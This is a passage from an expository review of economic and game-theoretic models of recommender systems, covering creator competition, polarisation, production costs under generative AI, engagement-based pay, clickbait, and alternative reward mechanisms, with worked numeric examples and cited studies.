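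"Eventually" could be a very long time. With 50 creators, 100 users and β at 1, the proof guarantees only that any particular round of recommendations has a chance of at least about 1 in 10²⁵⁷, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect polarisation on a human timescale. The simulations are better evidence about speed. Nearly all the runs with ten-number embeddings polarised within 1,000 rounds, though creators changed faster than the theorem allows.

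Lowering β, which raises the temperature, sped up polarisation. If the ranker spreads recommendations widely, every creator's audience is a sample of the same crowd, and all the creators drift in much the same direction. Hron and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about exploration, but their producers deliberately seek exposure from users who never change, whereas these creators just follow whichever users they reach.

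Two common remedies are to re-rank a feed to favour items unlike those the user has recently seen and to send a small share of traffic to creators at random. Both fail because they leave every creator with some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem still applies.

A platform might not notice the failure, because variety is usually measured as the average distance between creators. With 25 creators at one point and 25 at the opposite point, that average is 1.02. With 45 at one and 5 at the other, it is 0.37. Both systems offer users only two kinds of content, yet the evenly split one scores almost three times as high. In the MovieLens simulation, stronger re-ranking for variety raised this measure but also made the system more polarised. Lin and colleagues therefore propose averaging the absolute value of the inner product between creators, which reaches 1 when all creators are either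 identical or opposite.

Cutting each user's options to the k best-matching creators worked better. These are their results for 50 creators at β = 1:

| Creators each user can see | Average match with the user | Variety shown to each user | Tendency to polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no cut-off) | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
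| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The cut-off, top-k truncation, reduces some creators' chances of being shown to a given fan to exactly zero, so the theorem no longer applies. With 50 creators and k = 10, five separate groups can last indefinitely. If ten creators share a position, they fill all ten places for the fans nearby, so no other creator is shown to those fans and can pull them away.

Fifty creators placed at random in ten dimensions, however, would also score about 0.27, as in the last row, so showing each user only the closest creator preserved the variety the simulation started with and added none. The third column shows that each user ends up seeing a single kind of content, even though the platform as a whole has variety.

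Whether such an outcome counts as polarisation depends on the measure. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) extended the model by letting users influence their friends and by making users and creators partly stubborn. In its simulations of 600 users and 50 creators, each user sampled from a top five. A ranker that always picked the creators closest to a user's opinion produced distinct clusters of users around creators, which sharpened over time. Schüepp and colleagues count this as harm because they measure how cleanly users divide into groups, while Lin and colleagues worry about how few groups remain. A narrow ranker can preserve many groups while dividing users cleanly.

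Their remedy aims recommendations at the average opinion of people near the user in the social network. Including people up to three links away reduced clustering sharply while users stayed fairly satisfied. Extending this to six links reduced clustering further, but satisfaction dropped a good deal. Unlike a change in temperature, this remedy moves the target of the recommendations without scattering them more widely.

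Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, also simulated drifting users and found problems with both of the softmax settings they compared. With more exploration, one item went viral and collected over 100,000 more likes than the next most popular. With less, nothing went viral, but the feed became highly personalised and users saw and liked more extreme content.

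### A ranker that relearned from a campaign

Real rankers also retrain on what users do, which none of these models includes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night use, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users, until each had received one reminder.

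Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the bonus group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the comparison group, so the effect on users who received one was much larger. In the eighth week after the campaign and its bonus ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

They favour the explanation that the ranker had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders produced that data, and the ranker updated its estimates and showed these users more of what they liked.

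Several findings support this account over simple persuasion. The mix of videos in the feed changed for weeks, with the share of games videos up by about 4% and the share of book videos down by 2.4%. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained most. Time spent on live streams, which a different system selects, did not change. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% of its former share after the campaign, much less than games, which is slightly at odds with the idea that the ranker had missed celebrities. Luo and colleagues inferred the retraining from the feed and did not observe it inside the model.

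The experiment measured users and feeds and shows a ranker relearning, but it gives no evidence on whether any producer made different videos. It matters for equilibrium because the target that producers aim at can move without any producer or engineer intending it. It also suggests a benefit of exploration that the exposure game leaves out. In that game, random recommendations only make the match between users and content less precise, whereas in the experiment a handful of unusual recommendations made later matching more precise.

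### How far the assumptions hold

Hron and colleagues assume that producers know the users' embeddings and what every rival is making. They argue that this is a reasonable approximation for successful YouTubers, who have detailed data on their audiences and strong financial reasons to experiment. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), however, argues that creators make poorer choices because they see only their own results, while the platform sees the whole catalogue and all the users. Even a well-informed creator may judge a new kind of content too risky to try.

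Publishers may settle with less knowledge if the ranker divides exposure suitably. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024) studied rankers that give each document a weight g(d), which falls with its distance d from the user's query, and share exposure in proportion to the weights. Publishers lose utility as their documents move away from the originals. Each publisher learns by trial, seeing after every round only which change would have helped it most. A publisher has "no regret" if, over time, it does about as well as it would have done with the best single document chosen in hindsight.

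Madmon and colleagues proved that if g is concave, meaning that it is a straight line or bends downwards, the average of the publishers' positions over time approaches a pure equilibrium. For example, the straight line g = 1.1 − d gives documents at distances 0.1 and 0.5 weights of 1.0 and 0.6, and so 62.5% and 37.5% of the exposure. The softmax isn't concave, because its weight drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so the proof doesn't cover it. Publishers can still settle under the softmax, and in simulations by Dekel and colleagues they did so at every temperature tested. Under winner-takes-all attribution, they mostly kept moving.

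Hron and colleagues consider the least realistic assumption in their exposure game to be that creators fully control their items' embeddings. A YouTuber can change a title or a topic but can't see where the change moves the video in the embedding space. Current systems also differ from the game in how they rank. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a standard design that retrieves candidates using inner products of user and item embeddings, then orders them with more complex models. X's feed works this way. The exposure game therefore describes the retrieval step fairly well, but no single temperature determines how widely the whole system spreads attention.

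The limit of one item per producer matters most where content is cheap to produce. A mixed strategy can represent a producer who makes several kinds of item, but not one who makes more items than its rivals. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes each creator's subject and lets creators choose only how much to produce, at a cost that rises with output. The paper proves that this game always has exactly one pure equilibrium, whatever the temperature.

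In their model, precise matching satisfies users in the short run but reduces output. Suppose a sport creator and a chess creator serve one fan each, and each extra item costs the same to make. Each creator's equilibrium output is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a fan is shown their own topic. Raising p from 50%, which is purely random recommendation, to 88% cuts output by 58%, and raising it to 99% cuts output by 96%. Output falls because, once the ranker reliably sends chess fans to the chess creator, a second chess video attracts almost no new viewers.

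Field evidence suggests that people respond to exposure in this way, though slowly. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports a News Feed test in which Facebook showed posts by a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a three-week live test of a ranking method designed for competing creators. Among creators with over 1,000 followers, the number active each day was 0.2% lower than in the comparison group in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second, and 0.48% higher in the third, when the test ended.

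## Production cost and the choice between niche and general content

In the exposure game, every video has length one, so a producer can choose what a video is about but not how good it is. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) removes that limit and makes higher quality cost more to produce. Its model shows when producers who face the same audience make similar content and when they make different kinds of content. It also helps predict how genres change as generative tools make content cheaper to produce.

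### Genre as direction, quality as length

A video is again a list of numbers, p, none of them negative. Its direction is its *genre* and its length ‖p‖ is its *quality*. Doubling both entries of a video at (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.2, 1.6), which has the same mix of sport and chess but scores twice as high with everybody. Users have fixed lists u, also without negative entries. The ranker shows each user only the video with the highest inner product ⟨u, p⟩, as it would at a temperature of zero. Each producer makes one video and earns

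profit = number of users shown the video − ‖p‖^β

The producer pays the cost once, because digital copies are practically free. The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply cost rises with quality. Doubling quality doubles the cost when β is 1 and multiplies it by eight when β is 3.

This game never has a pure equilibrium. If two producers tie for a user, either can win that user outright by making its video slightly better. If nobody ties, a winning producer can save money by making its video slightly worse and still win. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study symmetric mixed equilibria, in which all producers draw their videos at random from the same distribution, and they prove that at least one always exists. They use the spread of that distribution to represent differences between producers. If every video in the distribution points in the same direction, there is a single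 genre, and otherwise producers specialise.

### When general content stops paying

If a sport fan is at (1, 0) and a chess fan is at (0, 1), a video that scores 1 with both is at (1, 1). Its length is 1.41, so it costs 1.41^β. Two videos that each score 1 with one fan and 0 with the other cost 2 in total.

| β | One video that scores 1 with both fans | Two pure videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
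| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the equilibrium changes at β = 2, where the two costs are equal. Below 2, all producers make an even mix of sport and chess and differ only in quality. Above 2, no single-genre equilibrium exists.

Suppose β is 4 and two producers both make even mixes. Competition pushes the quality of their videos as high as 1.19, where a video costs 2, the value of winning both fans. The sport fan gives even that video a score of only 0.84. A producer who switches to a pure sport video of quality 0.84 therefore always wins the sport fan, at a cost of 0.84⁴, or 0.5. That fan is worth 1, so the producer makes a profit of 0.5, while producers of even mixes make nothing on average.

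In general, each genre has a list with one number per user, which is that user's score for a video of length one in the genre, raised to the power β. A single-genre equilibrium exists only if no average of several genres' lists has a larger product, when its entries are multiplied together, than the best single genre's list. At β = 4, the best single genre is the even mix of sport and chess, whose list (0.25, 0.25) has a product of 0.0625. Averaging the lists for pure sport, (1, 0), and pure chess, (0, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so producers specialise.

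The more users' tastes overlap, the steeper the cost curve must be for producers to specialise. For two equally large groups of users separated by an angle θ, the threshold steepness is 2/(1 − cos θ), which is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees.

Whether a single-genre equilibrium exists also depends on how the cost combines subjects. The lengths above are the square root of the sum of squares. If cost depended only on a video's largest entry, a video at (1, 1) would cost the same as one at (1, 0), and a single-genre equilibrium would exist for any β. If cost depended on the sum of the entries, the threshold for the sport and chess fans would fall to 1.

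When there is a single genre, it maximises the product of all users' scores. With 60 sport fans and 40 chess fans, the genre's direction is (0.77, 0.63). This gives chess more weight than the average user's direction, (0.83, 0.55), where producers gather at a high temperature. If producers gave chess any less weight, a rival could win the chess fans at a low production cost.

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of producers. The number did matter in the earlier feed of 100 users, where somebody served the niche once its share of users exceeded 1/n. In that feed, content cost nothing to make and each producer had to pick one topic, whereas here producers can blend topics and adjust quality. Producers do divide more sharply when there are more of them. In one equilibrium at β = 2, an even mix scores 0.71 with each fan when there are two producers, 0.25 when there are five and 0.03 when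 there are eleven, while a pure video always scores 1 with its own fan. An even mix wins a fan only if it beats every other video with that fan, which a middling video rarely does against many rivals. Above the threshold, with infinitely many producers, the model has an equilibrium in which they make only pure sport and pure chess.

### Why specialists can keep a profit

In a single-genre equilibrium, all users agree on which videos are better. The worst video a producer might make attracts no users, so it must have zero quality and make zero profit, since a higher-quality one would lose money. A producer only randomises among videos with the same expected profit, so all its videos must make zero profit on average. Together, producers therefore spend as much on production, on average, as the audience is worth to them.

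With several genres, this argument fails because the worst video for the chess fan can be the best one for the sport fan. For two producers and β of at least 2, Jagadeesan and colleagues found an exact equilibrium. Both producers always make videos of the same length, (2/β)^(1/β), and vary only the mix. A pure sport video always wins the sport fan and never the chess fan. An even mix has a 50% chance with each, and a video 15 degrees from pure sport has a 93% chance with the sport fan and 7% with the chess fan. Every mix therefore wins one user on average and costs 2/β, which leaves a profit of 1 − 2/β. The profit is 0 at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 4 and 0.8 at β = 10.

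Neither producer gains by spending some of this profit on quality. At β = 4, raising a video's quality by 1% wins about 2% more users, worth 0.02, but it also raises the production cost of 0.5 by 4%, which is 0.02. Producers specialise across a range of blends instead of splitting cleanly into niches, and half of all videos are within 15 degrees of the even mix. It is unclear whether specialisation makes users better off, because specialists match tastes more closely but face less pressure to improve.

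Entry limits these profits because all the producers together can't earn more than the total number of users. With a thousand producers and two users, the average profit is at most 0.002 per producer.

### Cheaper production for everyone

Suppose two producers compete for one user, who is worth 1 to whichever producer makes the higher-quality video, and a video's cost equals its quality. If one producer chooses its quality uniformly between 0 and 1, a video of quality 0.3 from the other wins the user 30% of the time and costs 0.3, so it breaks even on average. Any other quality up to 1 also breaks even, and anything higher costs more than the user is worth. Both producers choosing uniformly between 0 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

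If the cost halves for both producers, each chooses quality uniformly between 0 and 2, because a video of quality q then wins with probability q/2 and costs q/2. Average quality doubles from 0.5 to 1, but each producer still spends 0.5 on average and makes no profit, so the user gets the whole benefit of the cheaper technology.

The result extends to any audience, number of producers and β. This is a derivation from the model, not a measurement of any market. If a tool multiplies everyone's cost by k, a video p costs k‖p‖^β. Let s = k^(1/β) p, so the cost is ‖s‖^β, as it was before the tool. Replacing p with s scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Producers choosing s are therefore playing the original game, with the same genres, odds and profits. Only quality changes, by a factor of k^(−1/β). A hundredfold cut in cost raises quality tenfold when β is 2 and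 about threefold when β is 4.

Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study the case where producers differ only in quality and also find that multiplying the cost by a constant does not change their results. They prove that the symmetric equilibrium in this case is unique, so the model has no symmetric equilibria other than the uniform distributions above.

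By this reasoning, cheap production alone doesn't make content more alike or more varied. But the derivation holds the number of producers fixed, and cheap tools attract new ones. With one user, a cost equal to quality and P producers, the average quality is 1/P across all videos and P/(2P − 1) for the video the user sees. Suppose the cost halves while the number of producers grows from two to ten. Average quality across all videos then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the user is better off because the average quality of the video they see rises from 0.67 to 1.05.

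Books are a partial comparison. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Average ratings and usage fell, but the number of modestly used books rose, and they estimate that AI books benefited readers slightly. These results match the direction of the arithmetic, though they attribute most of the lower usage of AI books to differences in which authors use AI.

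Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 11.3% of revenue. To compare older and newer books fairly, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted only sales before release and in the first 90 days after it. On that measure, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when counting only books with no AI text.

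AI text spread to every genre, but it appeared last and least often in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction. In those genres, revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. These are correlations, and genres can rise and fall for other reasons. The study also doesn't show whether human authors changed genre in response.

A large enough fall in cost can also drive out the creator, because users can make their own content. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models one creator who charges each user a fixed fee, and users who have access to the same tools. Suppose there are ten users, the fee is 1 and an item of quality w costs νw² to make. A user working alone would choose quality 1/(2ν) and get a benefit of 1/(4ν) after costs, so the creator must offer quality of at least 1 + 1/(4ν) to keep its audience. Its fees cover the cost of that quality until ν falls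 to about 1/150. By then, the items users make for themselves are about twice as good as the creator's, although at ν = 1 the creator's were better. The model has no genres, so we can't tell from it whether niche or general creators would go first.

### Cost changes that would alter genres

In the model, a tool changes which genres are produced if it makes some kinds of content cheaper relative to others. A tool that made it easier to be good at many things at once would do this, either by lowering β or by bringing the cost of a video closer to the cost of its strongest subject alone. If β fell from 3 to 1.5, the sport and chess specialists would go back to mixing the two subjects evenly, and their profits would disappear.

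*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas, some with a tool built on GPT-4. Evaluators rated how technical each idea was. Without AI, research staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and people working alone did about as well as two-person teams without it. A tool that lets specialists cover each other's subjects would produce this pattern, but so would one that gave everybody similar advice. The employees weren't competing for an audience, so the experiment is only an analogy for what might happen in a feed.

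Other tools could have the opposite effect. Suppose β is 2, so that quality 1 costs 1 and quality 2 costs 4. If a tool cuts the cost of quality 1 to 0.1 but leaves quality 2 at 4, a power curve through the two points has an exponent of about 5.3. The model therefore predicts more specialisation if generative AI mostly makes passable content cheap and leaves excellent content expensive.

The exponent β also affects which ranking rule a platform should prefer. Golrezaei and colleagues compare rules that give each quality rank a fixed share of exposure. Always showing the best item maximises the quality users see, whatever the value of β. But if the platform wants to raise the average quality of all submissions, and β is above 1, it should share exposure equally among all but the worst item. With three producers and β = 2, always showing the best item gives an average quality of 0.75 for users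 and 0.5 across submissions. Splitting exposure equally between the top two gives 0.62 and 0.56. When β is below 1, showing only the best item is better on both measures. A platform therefore wouldn't need to change its rule if production became cheaper by a constant factor, but it might if the cost curve changed shape.

A cost cut that reaches only some producers has different effects. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) analyse contests in which everyone pays for their effort and the highest effort wins, which is the one-user game under another name. They show that having a lower cost is equivalent to valuing the prize more. Applying their equilibrium to producers A and B gives:

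| Cost per unit of quality | A's quality | B's quality | Average quality the user sees | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | uniform, 0 to 1 | uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for both | uniform, 0 to 2 | uniform, 0 to 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for A, 1 for B | uniform, 0 to 1 | zero half the time, otherwise uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only A gets the cheaper tool, the user sees slightly worse content than before anyone had it. B can't profitably go above quality 1, so A has no reason to either, and B often doesn't compete at all. A keeps its savings as profit, and adding more producers with B's costs doesn't reduce that profit. But if a second producer gets the tool, competition between the two eliminates the profit, quality rises to the level in the second row, and producers with the old cost stop producing.

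This game has only one audience, so it can't show what the losers would do if they could move to a niche. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that differences in production cost would strengthen specialisation, but they don't model these differences. The extreme case, a rival whose content costs nothing to produce, needs a separate model.

### Film ratings and the model's limits

Jagadeesan and colleagues applied the model to the MovieLens film ratings, which Hron and colleagues also used. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to turn the ratings into user embeddings of between 2 and 40 numbers. They calculated which genre producers would choose if they all shared one, and estimated how large β would have to be before producers specialised.

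The shared genre generally differed from the average user's taste and gave more weight to content that was cheaper to make. In the sport and chess example, a tool that halves the cost of sport content but not chess content moves the shared genre from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45). A tool that is better at some subjects than others can therefore change what everyone makes, even if it helps all producers equally.

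Longer embeddings pick up more differences between users, which lowered the estimated threshold and makes specialisation more likely. A platform could thus influence how varied its content becomes by choosing the length of its embeddings. This is compatible with Hron and colleagues' finding that longer embeddings favoured the majority's tastes, since a feed can have more genres while most of them cater to the majority. The direct estimates of the threshold used random samples of only 20 to 40 users, with an upper bound calculated for the full set. The exercise involved no real film-makers, so it shows what the model implies for realistic tastes but doesn't test whether producers behave this way.

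The cost-scaling result also depends on the ranker always showing the top-scoring item. If the ranker used a softmax with a fixed temperature τ, the same change of variables would make multiplying all costs by k < 1 equivalent to lowering the temperature from τ to k^(1/β) τ. As videos improve, the gaps between their scores grow, so the ranker separates them more sharply. Low temperatures favour niche content in the exposure game, so across-the-board cost cuts might too.

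The model assumes that the platform knows every user's tastes exactly and that both the tastes and the ranker stay fixed. A real ranker has to learn what a new video is like, and a producer who spends more on quality may not be ranked higher for it straight away. As in the exposure game, the model also assumes that producers know how their rivals are likely to behave and that each makes only one video.

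The model also assumes that all producers have the same costs in every genre. In practice, a chess master can make a good chess video at a much lower cost than a football commentator can, and many people would rather make content about what they know than whatever pays best. The model leaves out these cost differences and preferences, so it can't measure content drift.

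## Paying producers for engagement or quality instead of exposure

In the exposure and quality games, a producer earns the same amount each time the ranker shows its work, however much the viewer engages with it. Many platforms instead share revenue in proportion to likes, clicks or watch time, which lets them influence producers through payment as well as ranking. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, note that platforms tend to reward established creators for engagement and new ones for exposure. They show that the choice between these rewards can determine how much users lose when creators compete.

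### What competition costs users

The *price of anarchy* is the highest user welfare that coordinated producers could achieve, divided by user welfare in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that competition doesn't reduce user welfare, and a value of 2 means that competition can halve it.

In the earlier feed with 60 sport fans and 40 chess fans, two producers competing for exposure both make sport videos. If users are satisfied when the feed shows them their own topic, only the 60 sport fans are satisfied. One video of each kind would satisfy all 100 users, so the price of anarchy is 100/60, or about 1.7.

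Paying only for satisfied viewers removes this loss. Sports producers then earn nothing from chess fans, so one of them gains by switching to chess, which leaves every user satisfied.

Exposure pay can do far more damage than this. Suppose a specialist can make a documentary that 10 enthusiasts would value at 1 each, while 100 casual viewers would value any filler clip at 0.02 and everything else at 0. One other producer makes filler. Under exposure pay, the specialist would make filler too, because it would reach 55 people, half of all users, while the documentary would reach only 10. Users would then get a total value of 2 instead of 12, a price of anarchy of 6. If casual viewers valued filler at only 0.002, the price of anarchy would be 51. Yao and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove that the price of anarchy under exposure pay can be arbitrarily large. With engagement pay,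 the specialist would make the documentary, because it would earn 10 from that and only 1 from filler.

### How far engagement pay limits the loss

Engagement pay doesn't always remove the loss. Suppose 11 users like a popular topic, nine other topics have one fan each, and ten producers choose one topic each. If all ten choose the popular topic, each earns 1.1, so none will switch to a niche that pays 1. Only 11 of the 20 users are satisfied, although the producers could satisfy everyone by each choosing a different topic. The price of anarchy is about 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the number of producers and niches grows. Yao and colleagues proved that it always stays below 2 with engagement pay.

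The guarantee improves when users choose from a longer list. In their model, the ranker shows each user the K items with the highest predicted match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's satisfaction with an item is the prediction plus a random term for what the ranker can't predict, such as the user's mood. The user picks the most satisfying item. A number β sets the size of the random term. When both β and K are large, the price of anarchy is below roughly

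1 + 1/[(1 + β) ln K]

so it falls towards 1, but only as fast as the logarithm of the list's length grows. The exact formula gives these upper limits:

| Items shown to each user | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.19 |

At β = 0.1, the random term typically moves an item's value by about 0.13. A ranker that predicts tastes this well gains only modestly from a list of realistic length.

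Random choice helps because it makes crowding less wasteful. A tenth sport video still gives sport fans a better chance of finding one that suits their mood. The proof also uses the fact that, with engagement pay, a producer earns at least as much as users would lose if its item disappeared. A very valuable niche therefore can't stay empty while producers earn little elsewhere. The guarantee holds for producers who keep changing their content, provided they learn well enough to have no regret in the long run.

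The limit of 2 therefore depends on paying producers for engagement, while longer lists and random choice bring it closer to 1. Earlier results were less favorable. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz found that the price of anarchy has no upper limit under their Shapley mediator, and a 2019 study by Ben-Porat and others found that it could be 2 when producers choose positions on a line and each user gets the closest producer. Yao and colleagues point out that these models either leave out randomness in users' choices or have producers compete for exposure.

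Their simulated outcomes were better than the guarantee. With five creators, lists of five and β = 0.1, the price of anarchy was 1.42 in an artificial population with one dominant topic. When creators chose among MovieLens films and experimented at the most useful rate, it was 1.10 with five creators and 1.02 with a hundred. The creators still made more drama, the most popular genre, than the best mix would include. In another artificial population, paying for exposure could raise the price of anarchy above 2 when there were more than ten creators.

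### Whether engagement pay produces specialists

In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) study what producers make when the platform rewards them for engagement. Each producer divides a fixed amount of effort among the entries of its embedding. With one entry for sport and one for another topic, a pure sport video is (1, 0) and an even mix is (0.5, 0.5). The producer's reward from a user is the chance that the ranker shows that user the item, multiplied by the item's score with that user. They prove that, under mild conditions, each producer in equilibrium puts all its effort into a single entry.

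This happens because a better match raises both the chance that the ranker shows an item and the pay for each showing. Suppose the ranker shows items in proportion to their scores, and a producer's pay for each showing equals the item's score. Rival items have a total score of 1 with a sport fan and 1 with a chess fan. A pure sport video scores 1 with the sport fan and 0 with the chess fan, so the ranker shows it to the sport fan half the time and it earns 0.5. An even mix scores 0.5 with each fan, so the ranker shows it to each a third of the time. It earns about 0.17 from each fan, or 0.33 in total.

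The result also depends on how the model limits effort. In Hron and colleagues' game, where every item is a vector of length one, an even mix is (0.71, 0.71). The same calculation would give this mix 0.29 from each fan, or 0.59 in total, which beats the pure video. Engagement pay therefore favours specialists when covering two subjects means halving the effort on each, but not necessarily when one video can cover both and keep more than half the effort on each.

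If each user cares about one topic and the ranker shows items in proportion to their scores, producers divide among topics roughly in proportion to each topic's number of fans, as they did in the sport and chess feed with ten producers. When producers are paid for engagement, each makes one kind of video even if there are only two of them.

Acharya and colleagues then used film, music and clothing ratings to simulate producers who took turns switching to their best option. With a softmax ranker at a temperature of 100, the producers all made the most popular kind of content. On the film data, they began to specialise at a temperature of around 10 and were most specialised at 0.01, the lowest tested. Users' satisfaction and producers' pay both rose as the temperature fell and ranking became more precise. However, very precise ranking was less stable. On the film data, the simulation reached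 an equilibrium in all 360 runs at temperatures of 0.1 or higher, in 342 runs at 0.01, and in 269 when the ranker always showed the best match.

Randomness helps users in Yao and colleagues' model because it enters through their own choices from a list, and they know their own mood. It hurts users in Acharya and colleagues' model because the ranker chooses for them, and a higher temperature makes it choose a worse match more often.

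### When engagement is not what users value

Both models treat engagement as a measure of satisfaction, which Facebook's points for comments on quarrelsome posts show to be a strong assumption. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate the two. A creator chooses a level of quality, q, and a level of gaming tricks, g, such as a sensational headline. In their simplest example,

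- engagement is q + g
- the user's welfare is q − g/t + α
- the creator's cost is q + γg

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of content that took no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those whose welfare is at least zero, because the user would refuse anything worse. A creator earns 1 if the user sees its item. Creators are thus competing for exposure, which the ranker allocates by engagement.

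Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add them until the user is about to leave. Beyond that point, any further tricks must come with more quality to keep the user. If t is 1 and α is 0.5, an item with tricks of 0.5 needs no quality, but an item with tricks of 1.5 needs quality of 1. The highest-quality content therefore also has the most clickbait.

Applying the paper's equilibrium formulas to two creators and the same t and α gives these averages for the item the user sees:

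| What the platform ranks by | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Nothing (random choice) | any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Immorlica and colleagues proved that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than choosing content at random whenever all users have the same tolerance for annoying content and get some value from content made without effort. Random choice gives creators no reason to make an effort, but no reason to annoy users either.

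Quality falls when tricks become more expensive, because creators compete until their spending approaches the value of winning the user, and money spent on tricks can't be spent on quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the expense of working out how to game them. Users might not benefit, though. In the table, making tricks free raises quality from 0.28 to 0.67, but the higher quality lets creators use more tricks without losing users, and users' welfare falls to zero.

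Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking if users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, because each creator then has to aim at a small group with a particular tolerance, and a small group doesn't justify much investment. If all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Differences between users can also weaken the welfare result. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking leads to higher welfare than random choice, and others in which it leads to lower welfare.

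They checked whether tricks and quality were correlated in tweets that 1,730 people had rated in a survey, measuring tricks by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is thin support because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so anger that attracts likes would produce the same pattern without any extra quality.

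To rank by quality, a platform would have to measure it. Immorlica and colleagues propose asking some users directly, and suggest that even noisy answers might be worth using.

### Rewards that fall when creators crowd together

Even a perfect measure of quality would not be enough if the reward rule still drew every creator to the popular topic. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines reward rules with two properties that sound fair. The first is merit, which means that a better match never earns less than a worse one and a creator never gains from a rival's improvement. The second is monotonicity, which means that the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. Exposure pay and standard engagement pay both have these properties.

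The ten producers who ignored nine niches illustrate the problem. In games of that form, any rule with both properties has only one equilibrium, in which every producer makes the popular topic. When there are many producers, users get at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible welfare, where K is the number of items each user sees. That limit is half with one item and five-sixths with five. The loss is larger when users pay less attention to lower-ranked items, and is about a quarter with the attention weights that Yao and colleagues use in their simulations.

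Their alternative, the backward rewarding mechanism, keeps the first property and drops the second. A creator's pay depends on its own score and on the scores of those ranked below it. Suppose a user gives full attention to the first item and half as much to the second, and three creators score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The pay is as follows:

- The first creator gets (0.9 − 0.8) × 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.35.
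- The second gets (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The third gets nothing, because the user never looks that far.

If the third creator improves to 0.7, the first creator's pay falls to 0.15 and the second's to 0.05. The total drops from 0.60 to 0.20, although the user still sees the same two items. Creators on a crowded topic therefore all earn less, which makes the niches more attractive. In the ten-producer example with one item per user, two equally good producers on the popular topic would both earn nothing, so all but one would leave.

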